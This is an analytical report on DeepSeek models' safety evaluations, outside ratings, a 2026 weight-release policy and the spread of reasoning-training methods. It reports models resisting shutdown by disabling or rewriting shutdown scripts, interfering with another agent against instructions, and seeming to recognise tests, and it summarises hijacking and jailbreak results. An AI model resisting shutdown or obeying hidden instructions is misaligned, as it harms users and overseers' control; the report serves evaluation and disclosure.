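On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its results for R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares these models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of the weights, so DeepSeek's filter was off. CAISI couldn't have run GPT-5 or Opus 4 this way, because they are available only through their developers' services or partners. The fairest comparison is with gpt-oss,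 the only downloadable American model in the evaluation, but CAISI's published summary doesn't give gpt-oss's safety results separately.

One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running the leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Ticong adds that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

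Hijacking mostly endangers honest users, such as a company that builds an email assistant on R1. CAISI's jailbreak test is more relevant to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

Cisco, DeepSeek and CAISI had very different interests and used different requests and attacks, but their results for versions of R1 were similar, at 100%, 86% and 94%. That agreement is the best evidence that the model's own safeguards offered little protection against jailbreaks.

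CAISI also tested for political bias and found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. For V3.1 the rate was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to Ticong. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that R1-0528's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, about the same share as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI warns that the scores from the two tests aren't comparable.

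CAISI found this bias in local copies, so it must come from the weights rather than a filter on DeepSeek's servers. People who download the model therefore get its political restrictions but not the filter that made R1 much safer in DeepSeek's own tests.

The announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The US government's AI plan also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's choice of comparisons therefore deserves scrutiny, but CAISI is not the only source for the jailbreak result.

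### Attacks on V4 Pro in 2026

CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in May 2026 and put it eight months behind the leading American models, but the evaluation covered only capability and cost. FAR.AI tested the model's safeguards the same month. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that jailbreaks succeeded in 98 to 100% of attempts in each area.

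None of the three attacks needed expertise in machine learning, and the slowest took about two and a half hours. Someone had already shared one of them on social media for use against an earlier model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, whereas a jailbreak can produce answers that comply but are useless.

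FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, so any safeguards there did not stop the attacks. For R1, DeepSeek had reported that its filter reduced the rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks to 4%. Either the company didn't use a similar filter on the V4 API or the attacks got past it. DeepSeek could still improve the API's safeguards, but it can't fix the copies of V4 Pro that people have downloaded.

The May test had no comparison models, but FAR.AI later tested four American models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no general jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to jailbreak, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of 100. Some closed American models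 therefore had weak safeguards too, but the best were far harder to jailbreak than V4 Pro.

Open weights don't fully explain V4 Pro's weakness either. In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud published a comparison that included three open-weight models, with all scores out of 100.

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Resisting jailbreaks | Resisting hidden instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
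| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.0 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 93.5 | 59.0 | 78.9 |

Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron, both downloadable, scored nearly as well as Claude. V4 Pro was furthest behind at resisting hidden instructions, the same weakness CAISI had found in earlier DeepSeek models.

Ubicloud tested jailbreaks with a fixed set of attacks from a published benchmark, so V4 Pro's score of 93.5 does not necessarily contradict FAR.AI's result. A model can resist most of those attacks and still fail against others, and an attacker needs only one that works. The high scores for Kimi and Nemotron are weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

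CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 provides a better comparison because CAISI also ran V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without added filters. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, which it judged probably more robust against hijacking than the other open models. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, though far more than the American ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than two months after V4, so around the time of V4's release a developer could give an open model stronger safeguards than DeepSeek did. Those safeguards would still not stop someone who removed them by fine-tuning.

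### Shutdown tests by two Chinese groups

The most recent tests cover how the models behave as agents. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the group used the public API and received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. The test period ran from 4 to 25 October, so the group presumably spent the first two weeks on earlier versions or preparation.

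The new version did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In another long task, it stopped a different agent's program to free memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

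The fall to 2% suggests that the model had no strong drive to stay active. Fangcun's researchers attribute the behaviour to a drive to finish the job. That problem is easier to manage because an operator can add the instruction, but they first have to know it is needed.

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tested V4 Pro 0813, the August version of the larger model. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of human control. Concordia tested the model through an API, with and without guardrails, but did not alter the weights. Even the results without guardrails therefore don't cover what someone could do by downloading the model and fine-tuning it.

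The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open models in all five areas. Its safety had improved substantially since April. For example, it was much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still less likely than the other models. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open models.

The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when the testers adapted jailbreaks to it. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia probably measured the falls without guardrails. If so, the guardrails made up for less than half of the loss in at least one area.

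The unguarded model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. The 40% figure is almost the same as Fangcun's 39%, but the two groups tested different models in different ways, so the match may be a coincidence. Because both groups found the behaviour often, it is unlikely to come from a flaw in one test.

Both groups also warn that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia saw this frequently in its shutdown tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, which would make the 40% figure too low, or it might treat the situation as fiction with nothing at stake, which would make the figure too high. The tests are therefore good evidence that the models can interfere with a shutdown, but they don't reliably measure how often the models would do so in real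 use.

### Who paid for the tests

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's evaluation. Concordia says the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. These protections are sensible, but an evaluator that hopes for more work still has a reason to judge its client leniently.

The other testers had interests too. Cisco and Enkrypt AI sell protection against the weaknesses they reported, Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology. FAR.AI and Fangcun had no obvious commercial interest in the result, but research groups get more attention for alarming findings than for reassuring ones.

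Several testers published results that weakened their own case, and these deserve extra weight. DeepSeek disclosed that R1, without added safeguards, gave unsafe responses to 86% of jailbreak attempts. Clark told Congress that Claude had answered about half of the biological weapons questions and that R1 posed no materially new risk. CAISI reported that a Chinese model had resisted every public hijacking attack, and Concordia published the shutdown result about its own client.

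### Why capability matters more as models improve

Anyone with the weights and the skill to fine-tune them can remove the model's refusals, so its capabilities set the limit on misuse. In 2025 Anthropic judged that R1 could not add materially to existing dangers. A year later, Concordia reported more concerning results for V4 Pro, which can help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, although it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beats human baselines on some biology tests and may make certain laboratory tasks easier for people without the relevant knowledge.

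Weak safeguards therefore matter more for V4 Pro than they did for R1, even though DeepSeek has improved them. They also matter to companies that intend no harm. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) points out that Concordia's results raise questions for businesses that prefer to host their own models. Self-hosting lets a business avoid sending its data to DeepSeek, but the business has to supply its own safeguards.

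## How outsiders rate DeepSeek's safety practices, and its 2026 release policy

Several organisations rate AI developers' safety practices, because testing a model can't show whether its developer looked for dangers before releasing it, or would hold back a model that seemed too dangerous. DeepSeek has done poorly in these ratings, partly because it published very little about safety until September 2025. In December 2026 it posted rules for deciding when to release a model's weights, then took them off its website within a day.

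### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the best-known rating, the AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on about 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people), governance, and information sharing. A panel of outside experts grades each company in each area. The overall score averages these grades on the US grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

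The first edition, in December 2024, covered six companies but not DeepSeek. The next two did include it.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) |
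| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D−) |

DeepSeek came last in July and second to last in December. By then it was close to Meta, which also releases weights, and far behind the three leaders. No company got more than a D on existential safety in either edition.

The index relies on published documents and a questionnaire, which DeepSeek did not return for the July edition. The institute cautioned that it was grading companies on practices such as self-governance and information sharing, which are less common among Chinese firms. It added that China already regulates AI, so Chinese companies have less reason to write their own rules.

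### What raters can see

DeepSeek's record shows that a rating can miss safety work a company has done but not published. The long safety report on R1 appeared in September 2025, two months after DeepSeek received its F. Much of the testing must have been finished by July, since *Nature* had to review the paper first. DeepSeek's grade may have risen in December partly because the panel could now read about this earlier work. The report was not flattering, though, because it showed that R1 did badly against jailbreaks without its filter.

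DeepSeek may have done safety testing that it has not published. In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had completed an evaluation of frontier risks, the severe dangers that the most capable models might pose. The report is a reason not to read a blank entry as proof that DeepSeek tested nothing, though it is poor evidence that the company tested well, because nothing is known about the evaluation's scope or timing. Digitimes also explains that a Chinese company might keep quiet because the authorities watch for threats from AI and firms fear that talk of risk would damage confidence in their products. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, told the outlet that American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money.

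Raters handle missing information differently. The AI Agent Index distinguishes between what is unknown and what does not exist, listing V3's safety policies as "Unknown" and its public model specification as "None". The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which Stanford CRFM prepared its inventory of DeepSeek's disclosures, does not need this distinction because it measures only disclosure. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information that the company makes public. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek scored 32 and ranked eighth of 13 companies, between OpenAI with 35 and Meta with 31. Alibaba scored 26, and IBM led with 95.

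DeepSeek scored below OpenAI even though it published much more about its training methods. The index also covers the sources of training data and how people use the finished model, and DeepSeek discloses little about either. For example, it says that it obtains some proprietary datasets under signed agreements with outside providers, but not what those datasets contain. A company's score on the index is not a measure of how safe or careful it is.

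### The industry commitments of December 2024

DeepSeek made safety promises before any of these ratings included it. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, signed AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them before release (red-teaming), protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work.

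The commitments set no capability level at which a company would have to withhold a model, and they gave no outsider the power to check compliance. DeepSeek released R1, its most important launch, within weeks of signing. The accompanying report contained no red-teaming results, which became public eight months later. DeepSeek may have done some testing before the release, but its promise of openness had little visible effect on how it released the model.

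### The policy of 3 December 2026

The new policy is much more specific. It is a 12-page summary of DeepSeek's internal rules on systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. 观察者网, which noticed on 4 December that the file had gone from DeepSeek's website, worked from copies that users had saved. DeepSeek begins by reaffirming its commitment to open weights, and then names four areas of risk:

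- **Cyberattacks**, in particular a model's ability to carry them out on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, where a model might make it easier to design, obtain or use a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation**, by persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or a few powerful decision-makers.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), this includes models that copy themselves, resist changes to their goals, or build and improve other AI systems on their own.

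In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators must answer three questions: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to illustrate the second question. A model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so poses a different risk from one that does both. That distinction is useful for a hosted model but less reassuring for a downloadable one, because anyone with the weights can train the model to behave differently.

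DeepSeek assesses its website and API separately from the release of weights, so approval for one does not carry over to the other. Before releasing weights, it has to test the model in all four areas with its service-level safeguards switched off. This is an improvement on its 2025 report, in which DeepSeek based its most favourable claims about R1 on results with the filter on.

A model's tier determines what else DeepSeek must do. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area and ignores overall benchmark rankings. It compares the new model with two reference groups, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models that their developers offer only through a controlled service. If $c$ is the new model's capability in one area, $o$ that of the best open model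 and $f$ that of the leading closed models, then roughly

$$\text{tier} = \begin{cases} \text{L1} & \text{if } c < o \\ \text{L2} & \text{if } o \le c < f \\ \text{L3} & \text{if } c \ge f \end{cases}$$

| Tier | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | Pass the ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Analyse how close the model comes to the red lines, apply safeguards, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's explicit approval |
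| L3 | Show in addition that a sufficient safety margin remains below the red lines, and record this internally |

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (智东西, 2026) gives the fullest description of the L2 conditions, which require DeepSeek to prioritize safeguards that keep working after release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training text could qualify, but a filter on DeepSeek's own servers would not.

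The red lines come from version 2.0 of a risk management framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The five kinds of red line span the four areas, and each depends on where someone uses the model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. DeepSeek paid Concordia to test V4 Pro, so the same organisation helped write the standard and carried out the main outside evaluation. Concordia has relevant expertise, but a second evaluator that had no part in writing the framework would be a useful check.

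The ethics committee has at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. It also reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports of serious incidents.

### A model that is dangerous in one area

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is weaker than the best open models in three areas (biology and chemistry, manipulation, and loss of control) but equals the leading closed models at hacking. The model is L1 in those three areas and L3 in cyberattacks. DeepSeek has to treat the weights as an L3 release, because the lower levels can't offset the highest one. A policy based on average ability might have allowed the release.

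DeepSeek would first test how well the model can hack with its filters off. Staff would then estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and compare the remaining risk with the red lines for cyberattacks. If they judged that risk to be far enough below the red lines, recorded their reasoning and won the committee's approval, DeepSeek could publish the weights.

If the margin was too small, DeepSeek could offer the model only through its website and API, provided that the filters there reduced the risk enough. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three other options: pausing the release, substituting another version of the model, or removing the dangerous capability. If DeepSeek weakened the model's hacking ability until it fell below that of the best open model, the new version would be L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could release it after an ordinary evaluation.

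A company that runs DeepSeek's models on its own servers to keep its data private could not do so with a model available only through the API.

### A threshold that moves with the competition

The tiers measure how a model compares with its rivals, not how dangerous it is. In Concordia's tests, the August 2026 version of V4 Pro was less capable than the best open models in every risk area. If those results are right, it would be L1 throughout and DeepSeek could have released it without any red-line analysis, even though Concordia found that it can help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The original R1 was probably the strongest downloadable model in at least one area when it came out, so it would have been L2 and needed the committee's approval. Yet Anthropic, a critic of DeepSeek, judged that R1 created no materially new national security risk.

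The references also rise over time. If the model in the example solves 70% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 68% for the leading closed model and 50% for the best open one, it is rated L3. If a year later the leading closed model solves 90% and another developer's open model solves 75%, the same model is rated L1, although its weights haven't changed and it can do as much damage to an unprotected computer as before.

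If open models stay about half a year behind closed ones in hacking, a model that matches the closed leaders today would fall to L1 in about six months. Another developer with no comparable policy could also lower the tier of DeepSeek's model immediately by releasing a stronger one.

There is a good argument for a moving reference. Once a more dangerous model is available for free, withholding a weaker one prevents little harm and deprives legitimate users of something useful. A delay of six months also gives software companies time to fix the flaws that such a model can find. But the argument works only for a single release. If several developers each go slightly beyond the best open model, every release looks harmless on its own, but the total increase in risk can be large. DeepSeek seems to have thought of this, because the policy requires its staff to record both the extra risk from each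 model and the cumulative risk. It's less clear what DeepSeek would do if the cumulative risk was high and the model was only L1.

Fixed limits would solve part of this problem. For instance, a developer could decide never to release weights that let a beginner carry out a particular kind of attack, whatever its rivals had done. The red lines resemble such limits, but DeepSeek has to do the red-line analysis only for models at L2 or above.

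### Who decides and who can check

The L3 rule depends on a "sufficient" margin, and DeepSeek gives no number for it. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, does not promise to publish its full margin analyses, and requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. The article wrongly places DeepSeek in Beijing, so these details deserve some caution.

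Expert judgement is hard to avoid because no test can measure exactly how much a model helps someone build a weapon, and tests of the same skill often give conflicting results. But all the experts with a vote appear to work for DeepSeek. Some come from the model and product teams, which have the most to lose from a delay.

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every release. In it, the company must confirm that it carried out the evaluation, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give its reasons for releasing the model. Researchers could then repeat some of the tests on the downloaded weights, which could reveal a false claim about capability but not a generous estimate of the margin.

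The policy includes tests without filters, but no published account of it mentions testing a model after fine-tuning has removed its refusals. Without such a test, DeepSeek could underestimate the risk from a model that can answer dangerous requests but refuses most of them.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can enforce the rules. 刘 doubts that companies will keep their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. That doubt is more pressing now that DeepSeek has taken the policy offline, perhaps to correct it or perhaps because it changed its mind. Until DeepSeek explains, outsiders can't know whether the rules are in force. If the file stays offline, a rating based on published documents might again give DeepSeek no credit for rules it is following in private.

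### Weights and methods

As described in Chinese and English news reports, the policy's restrictions apply to weights, not to what DeepSeek may publish about its training methods. The company counts technical reports among its safeguards for open-weight releases because they let outsiders examine the model and help customers use it safely.

DeepSeek also does not promise to keep publishing its methods. 智东西 reports that the company will issue technical reports only where appropriate. The cards and reports must include the model's architecture, its number of parameters and a description of its training data, but they need not give the RL algorithm or its settings. DeepSeek could therefore withhold the weights of an L3 model and still publish its full training method, or release the weights of an L1 model and keep the method secret.

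### What Alibaba and Tencent have done

Like DeepSeek, the Chinese developers Alibaba and Tencent were worried about open weights in late 2026. 观察者网 reports that the two had recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, so that releasing the weights would be less risky. These measures aim to change the model itself, whereas DeepSeek's policy mainly governs whether to release it. DeepSeek's approach covers more kinds of risk and gives the company a reason to stop a release altogether. Alibaba's and Tencent's protection has the advantage of remaining in the downloaded model, although someone with suitable text and enough computing power may be able to train the missing skill back in.

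## What the episode is said to show about proliferation

DeepSeek's release policy restricts the company's weights but lets it publish its methods. That makes sense if weights are the main danger, but people disagree about whether V3 and R1 show that they are. Some commentators conclude that developers should keep powerful models and methods out of careless hands. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argues that secrecy only delays rivals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that chips and strong base models matter much more than anything in DeepSeek's papers. DeepSeek argues that openness also helps the people who study and defend against AI.

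### The idea, the recipe and the weights

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of spread as one. When OpenAI published o1's scores, every developer learned that RL on reasoning traces worked, but only teams able to work out the remaining details themselves could use that knowledge. A written recipe such as the R1 paper helps any team with good engineers and a base model. Downloaded weights help anyone who can rent enough chips, even if they know nothing about training.

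R1 spread in all three ways on the same day, so it is hard to separate their effects. Other releases from those months are useful comparisons because each lacked something R1 had.

| Release | Date | Matched o1-preview in contest mathematics | Written recipe | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | – | No | No |
| Tülu 3 (Ai2) | November 2024 | No | Yes, with code and data | Yes |
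| QwQ preview (Alibaba) | 27 November 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | 20 January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Who got there without R1

DeepSeek released its first reasoning model, R1-Lite, 69 days after o1-preview, and R1 after 130 days. These intervals slightly overstate DeepSeek's speed, because it had published GRPO seven months before o1-preview.

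Alibaba was almost as quick. It released a preview of its QwQ model 76 days after o1-preview, and Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described it as clearly inspired by o1. Anyone could download the 32-billion-parameter model, but ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024) notes that Alibaba published no research paper with it. Moonshot's later comparison lists QwQ preview at 50% on AIME 2024, above the 45% OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. So an open model had caught up with o1-preview in contest mathematics nearly eight weeks before R1 was released.

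Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 is the best evidence of independent discovery, because a company that released its model on the same day as R1 can't have learned the method from R1's paper. Its technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), gives a score of 77.5% on AIME 2024, close to R1's 79.8%. The method is also close to GRPO. The model writes $k$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_k$ to a question $q$, and training moves the weights in the direction

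$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[(r_j - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_j \mid q) \;-\; \frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_j \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_j \mid q)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the $k$ answers. The first part makes better-than-average answers more likely. The second, whose strength is $\tau$, keeps the model close to the version that wrote the answers. GRPO uses the same baseline but also divides by the standard deviation.

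Moonshot also left out the value model, but for a different reason. A good value model would penalize a wrong step immediately, even though a model can learn something useful by making a mistake and correcting it. Moonshot therefore preferred to judge only the final answer.

Moonshot fine-tuned its model on a small set of long reasoning traces before RL, as DeepSeek did for R1 but not for R1-Zero. Of the two, only DeepSeek showed that RL could produce long reasoning at this scale without example traces. Moonshot was also stricter about its questions, excluding multiple-choice questions, which DeepSeek used for science, and any question that a model could answer correctly within eight guesses without reasoning.

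Ai2's *Tülu 3* shows that a training recipe may achieve little when its users have no evidence of what it can do. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published their method, data and code, but the gains were small. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K but only from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on MATH. Ai2 limited that model's answers to 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek at first allowed R1-Zero 32,768. The smaller model's RL run took 520 GPU hours, compared with R1-Zero's 101,000.

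*Tülu 3* gave readers a complete, working example but little reason to expect results like o1's from it. The R1 paper added evidence that the same kind of reward keeps improving results with a stronger base model, harder questions, longer answers and far more computation.

All of these companies except Ai2 were openly competing with o1, so their success doesn't show that they would have had the idea as early without OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also hire from the same pool of researchers and may have learned from one another informally. Still, at least three Chinese companies turned the idea into a strong model within about four months of learning that it worked.

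### How much time the R1 paper saved

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes judging open releases by their marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. For a training recipe, a natural measure is how much sooner other developers reached the same ability than they would have without the paper. Nobody can observe that difference directly, but the dates above allow a rough estimate.

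In the low case, only DeepSeek would have kept its method secret. Moonshot would still have published its report on the same day, and the Hong Kong group would have published its small replication five days later. Other teams might have needed about a month to notice and trust these less famous sources, so the R1 paper would have saved them that month.

For the high case, suppose Moonshot and everyone else had also stayed silent, so that each team had to work from o1's published scores. DeepSeek needed 130 days. Let another team be $k$ times as slow. With the R1 paper, ByteDance's researchers needed 57 days to beat DeepSeek's result on a 32-billion-parameter model, so assume the same for this team. The time saved is

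$$130k - (130 + 57)\ \text{days}$$

A team as fast as DeepSeek saves no time, one half as fast ($k = 2$) saves 73 days, and one a third as fast ($k = 3$) saves 203 days, or nearly seven months.

| Team | Only DeepSeek stays silent | Everyone stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong laboratory already working on reasoning | About nothing | Up to 2 or 3 months |
| Capable company or university group that starts late | About 1 month | Up to 7 months |

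The choice of $k$ is a guess, and a slow team would probably also take longer than 57 days to use the paper, which would reduce the saving. But the estimate leaves out any effect on other companies' willingness to publish. Stanford HAI notes that the Chinese company Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has since released the weights of some of its main ones. If DeepSeek's success persuaded Baidu and others to do so, R1 also sped up the spread of AI in this way.

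Alibaba's timeline offers a partial check. Alibaba released its finished model, QwQ-32B, on 5 March 2025 and described its performance as comparable to R1's (quoted in Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). Alibaba took 98 days to get from its preview to the finished model, while DeepSeek took 61 days to get from R1-Lite to R1. There is no sign that the R1 paper made Alibaba unusually fast, though Alibaba might have been even slower without it.

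The same date gives a low estimate of how much sooner the release of R1's weights made an open model of that quality available. If Alibaba would have released QwQ-32B on 5 March anyway, the difference was only 44 days. If R1 prompted or sped up that release, the difference was larger.

### The case for withholding

Few commentators have argued specifically that DeepSeek should have kept its training recipe secret. Matt Pearl, Julia Brock and Anoosh Kumar come closest, in a CSIS article on weak guardrails and open weights. They cite the security company Check Point, which confirmed that criminal networks were using DeepSeek to write programs that steal personal data. They call for a US ban on DeepSeek under the law Congress passed to deal with TikTok, and for government testing of the cyber risks of AI models.

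This evidence is about the model and its guardrails, not the R1 paper. Banning DeepSeek's app would not remove the weights or the paper from circulation. The argument extends to published training methods only if the paper helped other developers build such models sooner, some of those developers are careless, and the careless ones could not have built the models without it.

The replications support the claim about speed. Nearly all the early ones copied only the reward for right answers from *DeepSeek-R1*, so the part of the method that spread fastest contains no safety training, a problem that critics rarely mention.

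The claim that others could not have progressed without DeepSeek's publication is much weaker. Moonshot published a similar method on the same day, so if only DeepSeek had withheld its method, others would have been delayed by about a month. A longer delay would have required an agreement among competing companies in at least two countries, and no such agreement existed.

Every developer can say that someone else would have published anyway, so that argument doesn't excuse every publication. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase. A rule for withholding methods would therefore have to cover several developers at once and apply before the first of them published.

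### The case that secrecy buys little

Liang made this argument in a July 2024 interview, two months before o1-preview was released. In ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, he calls the advantage of closed development temporary and says, "Even OpenAI's closed source approach can't prevent others from catching up." He says DeepSeek's real advantage is a team that keeps learning, and that the company loses nothing by publishing, which helps it attract talented people.

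Three Chinese companies soon matched o1-preview or o1 in contest mathematics without OpenAI's recipe, which supported his view. But OpenAI had already revealed its most useful secret, that RL on reasoning traces worked. The episode shows that hiding the details of an announced success delays the best rivals by about four months, but not how long a company could protect a method that nobody outside knew about.

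American companies and agencies also accuse DeepSeek of copying American models. If those accusations are true of the first R1, DeepSeek worked faster partly because it had access to OpenAI's products, and closing accounts might have slowed it down more than keeping the training method secret did.

Liang qualifies his position in the same interview, saying, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." A four-month delay may give software companies enough time to fix flaws that a new model can find, and a weaker developer could take much longer to replicate the model.

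In May 2026, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek's gap with American companies in later training came mainly from high-quality labelled data. He said that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling, and that the bottleneck there was time, not money or chips. These remarks come from The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which translates parts of a leaked recording that he has not confirmed. If he is right, a paper about algorithms would do little to help a follower catch up now.

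### The case that chips and base models are the real limits

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that R1 "essentially replicates" o1 and was much less interesting as engineering than V3. He argued that the field was at a "crossover point" where any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model, because companies were still spending so little on RL that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected this to end quickly as companies raised their RL spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. He also wrote that American companies would achieve V3's cost savings through their own research, not by copying DeepSeek.

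The experiments on base models support part of this, because the same RL that greatly improved strong models did little for weak ones on hard problems. Liang also agreed about chips, saying in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The two men had opposite interests in export policy, which makes their agreement more convincing.

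The argument is less reassuring about proliferation than about competition. Amodei illustrates the value of spending with a made-up case in which a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. That corresponds to

$$S = 20 + 20\log_{10}\frac{C}{\$1\ \text{million}}$$

where $S$ is the score in percent and $C$ is the training cost. A published method that halves costs has the same effect as doubling $C$, and adds $20\log_{10}2 \approx 6$ points at every budget. If everyone adopts it, the richest company stays exactly as far ahead. But a developer that needs a score of 40% to build something dangerous can now get there with $5 million instead of $10 million.

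So a published recipe can let more developers reach a fixed level of dangerous capability even if it leaves their ranking unchanged. Liang's estimates suggest the effect could be large. He said in 2024 that the best Chinese methods needed twice as much computation as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training, and that less efficient use of data doubled the requirement again, to four times as much. A developer in that position could gain as much from learning better methods as from quadrupling its chips.

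Amodei's prediction that the crossover would end quickly has not come true yet. Nearly two years later, several companies still release open reasoning models only months behind the best public ones. Chips may still matter, because copying may have helped these companies and some have obtained chips despite the controls. In leaked minutes of the 2026 meeting, Liang told investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

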